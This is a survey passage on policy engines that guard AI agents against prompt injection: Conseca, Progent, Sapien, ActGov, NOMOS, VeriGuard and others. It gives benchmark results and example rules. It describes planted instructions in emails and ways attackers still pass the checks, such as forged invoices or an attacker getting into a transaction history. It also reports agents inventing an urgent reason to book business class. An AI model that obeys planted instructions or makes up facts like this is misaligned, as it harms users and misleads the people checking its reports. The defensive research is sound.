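FORGE's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, compares a policy based on labels with a more selective one. The label policy, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Palumbo and colleagues' own provenance policy examines each action and its arguments. It might allow a payment after the agent has read a stranger's text, provided that the user asked for the payment and the account number came from an acceptable source. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model, and every configuration in this table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

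| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model-chosen list of tools for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The label policy stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. The provenance policy was about as secure and much less disruptive, though it still reduced task completion by about 21 percentage points when there was no attack. The simple list of tools let more attacks through but left the agent more useful than either FORGE policy did. A retailer that caps refunds at $100 might accept more attacks for a more useful agent, while a bank might not.

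Speed was a smaller problem. In the airline test, FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once. Most of the extra time came from agents retrying after a refusal.

FORGE can't account for actions or influences that its software doesn't record, such as a message that an agent sends through an unmonitored connection. It also has no built-in support for time, so an hourly limit is easier to write in Dogwood. And the company has to set the policy before the agent starts. The courier rule works because somebody at the retailer foresaw that agents would email third parties and decided which data counts as private. FORGE doesn't infer from each new request which actions the user wants to permit.

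## How can permitted actions be specified when the task is not known in advance?

The retailer can write rules for its customer-service agent in advance because the agent has one job. Suppose it also gives its office staff a general-purpose assistant that can read email, search files, send messages and make payments. An employee asks the assistant to refund a client who overpaid last week. An hour later, the same employee asks it to summarize the inbox, and one of the emails contains planted instructions to pay a fraudster.

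Suppose an assistant is asked to refund a client and, in a separate task, to summarise email that includes a fraudster's request for payment. Only the refund needs the payment tool. A fixed rule that permits payments may let the fraudster get paid during the summary, but one that forbids them would block the refund. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe this dilemma with a similar pair of requests and conclude that the policy has to depend on the task. A cap on payments would limit the loss, but it would still allow payments during the summary, when the assistant has no reason to pay anyone.

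### A policy for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes an approach called contextual security and describes Conseca, a prototype built at Google. A separate language model writes a new policy for each user request. It receives the request, the tools' documentation and some "trusted context", which is information that the developer believes an attacker can't alter. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy. An instruction planted in data that the agent reads can't change the policy, because the policy writer doesn't receive that instruction.

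In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The trusted context includes her username and the known email addresses. The resulting policy includes these rules:

| Tool | Permitted? | Conditions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent" | The task requires urgent replies |
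| `delete_email` | No | | The task doesn't involve deleting emails |

The reasons allow a person to check the policy before the agent starts or audit it afterwards.

The developer has to decide how much context the policy writer should trust. Given a list of colleagues' addresses, the policy writer can restrict the agent to emailing the user's team. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so if the list includes strangers' addresses, an attacker could use one to pass instructions to the policy writer.

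Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks involving files and email. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

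This was a small test, but the idea is now available in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Its `enableConseca` setting, which is off by default, generates policies from the user's prompt.

Conseca generates the whole policy before the agent has read anything. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks in her manager's email, Conseca has to generate the policy without information about which tools those tasks will need.

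### Revising the rules during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls based on the tool's name and arguments, and any call that no rule allows is denied. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and may propose a new version after a tool call, based on the result.

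An attacker may have written part of that result, so Progent doesn't simply accept the proposal. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the proposed policy allows, an SMT solver checks whether

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

If so, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the new policy is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed:

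| What the agent reads | Proposed change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Allow Slack messages only to `alice` | Applied automatically |
| A planted instruction says to forward the inbox to an outside address | Allow emails to that address | Expansion, and the approver can refuse |

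With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion of the policy approved automatically. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to check.

But AgentDojo hardly tests whether a policy can adapt. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its initial plan. The paper's own benchmark has 60 tasks that all require replanning, and it includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the agent to log in first. An agent defended by Progent completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended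 one. The paper attributes this to the larger number of tools, which makes it harder to assign the right permissions.

### Policies that describe a sequence of calls

A Progent rule looks at one call at a time, so a model has to rewrite the rules whenever the permissions should change. Sapien, which Google researchers published in October 2026, puts the expected changes into the policy itself. It uses regular expressions, which normally describe patterns in text, to describe sequences of tool calls:

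```
read_inbox . send_email       read the inbox, then send an email
read_inbox + read_calendar    read one or the other
search_web*                   search any number of times
(...) || (...)                do both subtasks, mixing their steps freely
```

One of Tiffany and colleagues' examples is the request "Pay my Acme invoice". A policy for it could look like this:

```
list_invoices@inv . pay_invoice(
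    vendor = "Acme",
    amount = PREDICATE(is_billed)
)

def is_billed(amount):
    return any(i["vendor"] == "Acme" and i["amount"] == amount
               for i in inv.result)
```

The agent must list the invoices before it pays one. `@inv` saves the list under the name `inv`, and `PREDICATE` runs a short Python function on the amount that the agent proposes. The function returns true only if the saved list contains an Acme invoice for exactly that amount. Suppose the list contains an Acme invoice for $1,240 and a $900 invoice from another supplier, Zenith:

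| Proposed call, in order | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme $1,240 | Deny | The agent hasn't listed the invoices |
| List the invoices | Allow | |
| Pay Zenith $900 | Deny | The vendor must be Acme |
| Pay Acme $12,400 | Deny | No Acme invoice has this amount |
| Pay Acme $1,240 | Allow | |
| Pay Acme $1,240 again | Deny | The policy allows one payment |

The policy writer never reads the invoices, but the check depends on them. Tiffany and colleagues consider this safe because an attacker who plants text in an invoice can't change the check. But an attacker might still satisfy the check by getting a forged Acme invoice onto the list, and the policy would then permit the agent to pay it.

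### Keeping track of progress

Sapien converts each policy into an automaton, which is a set of states connected by the calls that lead from one to the next. The invoice policy has three:

```
start --list_invoices--> list read --pay_invoice--> paid
```

The engine allows a call only if it leads out of the current state and its arguments pass the checks.

Tracking is harder when two subtasks overlap. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to Bob's question. Each subtask starts with an email search, and the policy doesn't specify the search terms. When the agent searches for "Bob", the engine can't tell which subtask the search belongs to, so it keeps both possibilities:

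| Call | Possibilities that remain |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | This search is for the invoice, or it is for Bob's question |
| Search for "Acme" | "Bob" was for the invoice and "Acme" for the question, or the reverse |
| Forward message 9, an Acme invoice | "Acme" was for the invoice and "Bob" for the question |
| Reply to message 7, from Bob | The same, and both subtasks are complete |

Forwarding message 9 leaves only one possibility, because only the "Acme" search returned an Acme invoice. The engine blocks a call only if no remaining possibility permits it, so the agent can do the subtasks in any order.

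### Parts of the policy that wait for data

Some requests don't specify the task at all. If Bob asks the agent to do the tasks on his online to-do list, Sapien's first policy is short:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

`defer` leaves part of the policy unspecified until the agent has fetched the page. Sapien then sends the page's text to the policy writer as a new instruction and adds the resulting rules to the policy. For example, if the page contains instructions to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of `notes.md`, the new rules permit one forwarded message and one new email, each to a fixed recipient.

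This lets outside text reach the policy writer, which Conseca was designed to prevent. Tiffany and colleagues reply that Bob delegated the decision to the page, so its contents are effectively part of his request. That is reasonable for a list that only Bob can edit, but much less reassuring if he asks the agent to follow any instructions in a supplier's email.

Code can't check whether the email to Alice is a faithful summary of `notes.md`. For such cases, a Sapien rule can ask a language model a yes-or-no question, giving it only the file and the proposed email. Text planted in the file might cause the model to answer yes incorrectly, but the other rules would still limit the agent to sending one email, and only to Alice.

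### How many attacks Sapien rules out

Most tests of prompt injection plant an instruction and count how often the agent carries it out, so a good score may reflect the model's own resistance as well as the policy. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and examined whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check returned the answer the attacker wanted, and that a hole filled from the attacker's text permitted everything.

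They assumed the policy writer was faithful, meaning it followed its instructions as long as its input contained no malicious text. It could still make mistakes, and an attack that exploited one counted against Sapien. But the results don't cover a policy writer that someone has tampered with.

The comparison was a list of permitted tools that a model generated for each task. AgentDojo has short tasks. Toolathlon has longer ones, often dozens of steps, with more than 600 tools available in total. The table gives the share of attacks that each policy ruled out:

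| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, tool list | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

The AgentDojo figures cover 949 attacks. The Toolathlon figures in the table cover only 40 attacks per model, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance. Tiffany and colleagues ran the full set of 212 Toolathlon attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the tool list ruled out 32.4% of them and Sapien 64.6%.

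A list of permitted tools can stop an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. Attacks on AgentDojo often did. On Toolathlon, the attacks used the same tools as the tasks, so restrictions on arguments and order mattered more. The tool list is a rather weak baseline because Conseca's policies restrict arguments too. Tiffany and colleagues didn't test Sapien against Conseca or Progent. Progent's 1.0% attack success rate isn't comparable with these figures, because that test didn't assume a hijacked agent.

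On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien permitted depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent works out a walking route for a student and saves it to a file. A hijacked agent could save a route through dangerous construction zones, and no rule about tools or file names would prevent it.

Sapien had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models attempted, they completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. The tool list did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon overall, partly because its author had to permit or forbid each tool completely. In one AgentDojo task, for example, an emailed to-do list asked for a reply, but the tool list's author had forbidden sending email as too risky, so the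 task failed. Sapien waited for the email's contents and then permitted a reply only to its sender.

The main drawback is the delay. Sapien took an average of 43 to 100 seconds to write a policy for an AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and 148 seconds for a Toolathlon task with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. The deterministic checks took less than a millisecond. The delay could be acceptable for an office assistant that works for ten minutes, but a customer who asks about a cracked kettle shouldn't have to wait a minute before the agent looks up the order.

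### Preparing the rules before deployment

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, do most of the work before any user makes a request. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks that got through. An SMT solver then searches for a case in which the draft would violate a stated safety requirement, and the model revises the rules until the solver finds none. Administrators review the result and freeze it. The rules are of three kinds:

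- Task permissions limit each request to the tools and resources it needs.
- Hard invariants apply to every task. One example is a ban on sending data outside the company because untrusted text said to.
- Procedural obligations require something to happen first, such as a user's approval when the origin of an argument is unclear.

The solver can't reason about free text, so ActGov describes each proposed call with a fixed set of facts. These facts include whether the tool sends data outside, whether the task permits the tool, and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code works out some of them, and a language model fills in others by choosing from a short list of values. The solver's guarantee therefore depends on the model choosing correctly. If the model labels a fraudster's account number as coming from the user, the rules may permit the payment.

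Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest without a defence:

| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, none | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo, none | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
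| AgentDojo, Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |

ActGov was much less disruptive than Progent on AgentDyn, but Progent completed more tasks on AgentDojo, where plans rarely change. CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any data, completed no AgentDyn tasks.

On AgentDyn, ActGov stopped nearly all of the 8.6% of attacks that would have succeeded against this model, but it also lowered the agent's task completion rate by about 17 percentage points when there was no attack. That tradeoff makes sense for an assistant that can transfer large sums of money, but probably not for one that drafts meeting notes. With the other three models tested on AgentDyn, the rate fell by only 0 to 3 points.

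These results came from rules that Zhang and colleagues had developed on the same benchmark. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks instead of 60.0%. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. Rules prepared in advance seem to work only if they cover the kinds of task that users later request, and a company can't guarantee that for a general-purpose assistant.

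The agent's performance also depends on the quality of the model that writes the rules. The main results relied on GPT-5.5 and human review. In a fully automatic version with less training data, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks with rules written by DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only about 30% with rules written by two other models.

### Vague requests and wrong guesses

A task-specific policy can't be more precise than the request behind it. *Trident* (2026), which presents another system of this kind, compares requests by how much they leave to outside data:

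| Request | What the policy writer knows in advance |
|---|---|
| Email Jane that I'll be 15 minutes late | The whole action |
| Finish the tasks in Jane's email about this weekend's buffet | The source and the subject, but not the actions |
| Do what Jane's email says | Only where to look |

In the last case, no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker has added to the email. Even a seemingly clear request can be ambiguous. If a user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify the request before the policy is written, but Sapien doesn't do this yet.

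The policy writer also has to guess what the data will look like. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database called it "London Luxury", so a rule that required the full name would block the right booking. Similarly, if the supplier in the Acme policy appears on the invoice as "Acme Ltd", the function finds no match and the supplier doesn't get paid.

Agents can sometimes recover from such mistakes because Sapien identifies the failed check. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, they got past 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls led to a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. The AgentDojo blocks mostly affected the action the user had asked for, such as changing a scheduled payment, and there was no other way to do it.

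### When the user asks for something forbidden

Progent, Sapien, ActGov and *Trident* all treat the user's request as trustworthy. Sapien is meant to keep the agent within the request, but it doesn't judge whether the request is acceptable. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a friend's company $7,200, a policy writer that follows the request produces a policy that permits the payment.

The problem is worse for the retailer's customer-service agent, because its users are strangers. If a fraudster asks for two refunds on one kettle, a policy based on that request permits both. So the retailer can't replace its own rules with policies based on customers' requests.

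Instead, it can require every action to pass both. Suppose the retailer's rule for the office assistant allows payments of up to $5,000 to vendors on file, and Acme is one of them:

| Situation | Task-specific policy | Retailer's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks the assistant to pay Acme's $1,240 invoice | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| An employee asks it to pay a $7,200 Acme invoice | Allow | Deny | Deny |
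| A planted note requests $1,240 for Acme during an inbox summary | Deny | Allow | Deny |

*Trident* is built around this arrangement. An administrator writes a root policy, which neither the agent nor the user can change. For each request, a language model writes a ceiling within the root policy and a narrower current policy, which sets what the agent may do at the moment. In the main example, an employee asks the agent to handle a caterer's email and pay the bill. The root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to vendors on file. The ceiling allows one such payment, but the current policy allows none until the agent has looked up the caterer in the company's vendor records. It then allows one payment, only to the account in those records, so the agent can't pay an account that an attacker has added to the email.

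The employee can approve an action that exceeds the ceiling, but not one that exceeds the root policy. So if the caterer's bill is $6,000, the employee's approval isn't enough. The policy can't catch an inflated bill below the cap, because no trusted record states what the caterer should charge. If someone changes the bill in the email from $2,000 to $4,900, the policy permits the payment, although the money still goes to the real caterer. On *Trident*'s own benchmark of 45 tasks, the system completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person handled the approvals.

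Progent instead checks the organisation's generic policy first and consults the task-specific policy only if the generic one neither allows nor forbids the call. Both "allow" and "forbid" decisions in the generic policy are therefore final. If the retailer's generic policy said "allow payments of up to $5,000", the assistant could make such a payment while summarising an inbox, because Progent would never consult the task-specific policy. The retailer should instead use the generic policy to forbid payments that are above $5,000 or go to vendors that aren't on file, and leave other payments to the task-specific policy. Shi and colleagues used generic "allow" rules only for harmless tools that read data.

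In Cedar, a forbid overrides any permit, so the policy writer could supply the permits for each task while the retailer supplies the forbids. The retailer would still have to write the forbids separately, because a policy writer that receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation has no information about the retailer's $5,000 cap on payments.

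## Can a company's written rules be turned into enforceable policies automatically?

The retailer's policy document for staff probably already includes its $5,000 cap on payments. A language model can translate much of such a document into rules for a policy engine, and ordinary software can catch many rules that could never work. It is harder to check that a working rule means what the company intended.

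### A refund policy in four sentences

Suppose the document's section on refunds reads:

> Refund customers for items that arrive damaged, if they report it within 30 days. Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, except for loyal customers. Confirm the amount with the customer before issuing a refund. Afterwards, tell the customer when the money will arrive.

An experienced employee can follow this, but a translator has to settle several points that the text leaves open:

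| Words in the policy | What the translator must settle |
|---|---|
| "damaged" | No tool returns this fact, so where does it come from? |
| "within 30 days" | Does the period start with the order or the delivery? |
| "loyal customers" | Who counts as loyal? |
| "except" | May a loyal customer get a refund of any size without approval? |
| "Confirm … before" | The refund call doesn't show whether the customer agreed |
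| "tell the customer" | No single tool call shows that the agent failed to do this |

The retailer has to decide some of these points and supply data for others. If "loyal" means five orders in the past year, the order system must send that count to the engine. An employee might have to check a photo for damage and record the result, because otherwise the rule would depend on the customer's claim or the model's output.

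The last two sentences are about the whole conversation. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. The retailer's could look like this:

```
¬ refund  W  confirmed      no refund until the customer confirms
F  arrival_date_sent        the agent must eventually send the date
```

`W` means "weak until", so if the customer never confirms, the agent is never allowed to issue the refund. `F` means "eventually". An engine that only blocks actions can't make an agent send an email, but MENTOR treats ending the task as an action and blocks it while a duty is outstanding. It also tells the agent which call would help fulfill the duty.

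### Translating single sentences into Cedar

Amazon's gateway lets administrators write rules in plain English. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises them to name the principal, the tool and the exact conditions. "Allow processing refunds under $500" is incomplete because it doesn't specify who may do it, and a "reasonable" amount is too subjective.

Suppose an administrator writes "Allow the user support-agent to issue refunds of at most $100". As AWS describes the process, a language model first drafts a Cedar rule. Cedar's validator then checks it for unknown tools and arguments, Cedar Analysis checks it for logical errors, and any errors guide the corrections. The result might be:

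```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "support-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

AWS reports that this feedback makes the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar process on 100 tasks, each with a formal target that the rules had to meet. GPT-5.5 met the target on 85 tasks with one attempt and no feedback, on 94 when it could revise its rules using Cedar's error messages, and on all 100 when the feedback also specified whether to tighten or loosen the rules.

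Such feedback can't resolve an ambiguous sentence. If the retailer writes "allow refunds when the item is damaged or late and the price is under $100", the price limit might apply to both cases or only to late items. Under the second reading, the agent could refund a damaged $2,000 television. Both versions are valid Cedar, so the analysis can't show which one the retailer meant.

In August 2026 AWS extended the service to Dogwood, its language for rules that depend on earlier events. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists rate limits, prerequisites and cumulative effects among the rules Dogwood supports. Ambiguous wording matters here too, because "Refund at most $100 per conversation" could refer to requested or completed refunds. Only a limit on requested refunds holds when several requests arrive at once.

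### Extracting rules from a whole document

Staff policies rarely consist of tidy one-line permissions. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns a whole policy document into rules for a deterministic gate. A person first prepares a list of conditions for the domain, such as "the user has not confirmed". For each condition, that person also writes the code that evaluates it and records which arguments it reads and which tools can change it. The compiler then works in four steps:

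1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using only the prepared conditions and the available tools. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary code compares the candidates with the tools' descriptions and repairs or rejects any that couldn't work. It then keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced.
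4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of the repairs and rejections.

The model may only write rules for when to block a tool. An earlier version gave it more freedom, and it wrote some rules backwards, blocking what the policy permitted.

One retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

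Yu and colleagues counted such defects in policies for a simulated airline and a simulated retailer:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retailer (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The agent needs confirmation just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
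| The rule covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped unstable candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The main extraction used Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, but a much larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake. The checks don't need a solver because they only compare lists of tools and arguments. But they look for most problems one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other.

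A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. To catch such mistakes, Yu and colleagues replay the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent completed its task. They flag any rule that refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in these successful conversations, and no airline or retail rule reached that level.

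### What the gate accepts as a fact

To enforce the retailer's third sentence, a gate has to check whether the customer confirmed the refund. It can't rely on the model's report of this, just as it can't for a manager's approval, because a model may make up a fact even without an attacker. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason for a trip so that they could book business class.

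The NOMOS gate takes facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the customer's messages. If the customer writes "yes", the gate records a confirmation, but it ignores a claim from the model that the customer agreed. Each confirmation covers one attempted change. In one airline test, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. This limit prevents an agent from changing the details after the customer has agreed, but it can also block harmless retries.

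The gate still depends on the data its tools return. Yu and colleagues' banking policy allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker who appeared in that history, for example by sending the user a small payment, would become a permitted recipient.

### How well the compiled rules worked

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues also used. Gemma 4 26B played both the agent and the customer. A separate set of hand-written rules measured how many of the agent's changes to the database violated the policy:

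| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that violated the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retailer: changes that violated the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retailer: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in task completion could be due to chance, although the airline agent became significantly more consistent over repeated attempts. The violation rates depend partly on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer. The gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

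The compiled airline rules also performed about as well as hand-written ones. Agents completed 47.6% of tasks with the 10 compiled rules and 42.8% with the 16 hand-written rules. Compiling them took 40 calls to a model that ran on the company's own computers.

For prompt injection, Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo. It has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas:

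| Area | Successful attacks, without → with the gate | Tasks completed when there was no attack, without → with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The gate made the Slack agent nearly useless. Its rules allow the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user has named, but ordinary Slack tasks often involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading messages. The banking agent lost much less usefulness, because users usually pay somebody they have named or paid before. The zero for banking also leaves out 8 of 288 attacked runs in which the agent sent an injected payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the rules allowed.

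On the same banking tasks, Progent, which generates a policy for each request, let 5.6% of attacks succeed, and its agent completed 62.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Most of the successful attacks exploited requests such as "pay the bill", which don't name the recipient. A policy based on such a request can't restrict who receives the money, but the company's written policy can.

### Proving that code meets its specification

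A compiler can also translate a policy into ordinary program code. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) turned policy documents into code that guards each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, this system rewrites the code until it passes tests based on examples that a language model generated.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a formal proof. A language model writes a Python function that enforces the policy, along with a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. For the retailer's limit, the contract might be:

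```
Before:   amount_cents is a whole number
Run:      check_refund(amount_cents)
After:    if the result is "allow", amount_cents ≤ 10000
```

VeriGuard then refines the code in three stages. It first asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. Next, it generates tests and corrects the code until it passes them. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. If the proof fails, VeriGuard uses the error to correct the code again.

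Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on simulated agents under four kinds of attack. They compared it with an LLM judge that received the same information and decided directly whether an action complied. No attack succeeded with either defence, but VeriGuard let the agents complete more tasks:

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, LLM judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
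|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

It is unclear how much the proof contributed. When Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one at a time, the first draft of the policy reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added the proof. In a separate test with web agents, VeriGuard caught at least 99% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong.

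The proof also has two gaps. When the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments, so even a correct function may check the wrong amount. A language model also wrote the contract, and if it put the same wrong limit in both the function and the contract, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that users must check that the contract matches what they meant.

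### How often a valid rule is the wrong rule

Vatsa and colleagues measured this gap. Their system, AutoCedar, breaks a policy into small statements, and a person or a model approves each one. It then uses the approved statements to calculate two kinds of limit. A floor contains requests that the final rules must allow, such as a $38 refund on the customer's own order. A ceiling contains everything that the rules may allow, such as refunds of up to $100. A model then writes the rules, and a solver checks that they allow everything in the floors and nothing outside the ceilings.

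In the main test, the system received 200 requirements in plain English, each with a correct Cedar policy that the system didn't see. The solver compared the results with the correct policies over all possible requests:

| Method, both with GPT-6-Luna | Policies finished | Policies that matched the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation by the model | 200 | 132 (66%) |
| AutoCedar | 197 | 178 (89%) |

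All 197 of AutoCedar's finished policies passed their own formal checks, but 19 were still wrong. Each mistake was in the approved target, and in 17 cases the target required the policy to allow something it should have denied. The error rate could be higher for real documents, because a model wrote the requirements used here from precise specifications, which made them unusually explicit.

Some mistakes are in the schema, which defines the facts that a rule can refer to. In another example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets band members download an unreleased album. If the schema records only that somebody is a "band member", members of any band can download it. The solver can't detect this, because the schema can't express which band a person belongs to. On requirements from three real software projects, AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its rules decided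 268 of those correctly. Direct translation could express 253 and decided only 109 correctly.

A translation can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translated an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. One model wrote the rules, Cedar's tools checked them for errors, and another model judged whether they matched the text. Other researchers had previously hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules. Mondl and colleagues also added rules that a model had copied from the existing tools' code.

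Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary medical tasks through the Cedar rules. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. But the benchmark's tasks weren't designed for this policy, and the test didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job. The rules that blocked calls most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. Mondl and colleagues found in their field tests that developers turn protections off completely when the rules are too narrow.

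### What review has caught

Researchers who translate policies into logic for solvers and proof checkers also rely on people to guide or correct the translation. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translates tool policies into constraints that a solver checks at each call, and Yu and colleagues note that a person guides the translation. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model helped draft the policies and people corrected them by hand. The paper warns that its proofs can't catch errors or omissions in that step. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalising the policies took a few hours for each benchmark, and that its researchers had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they audited the results.

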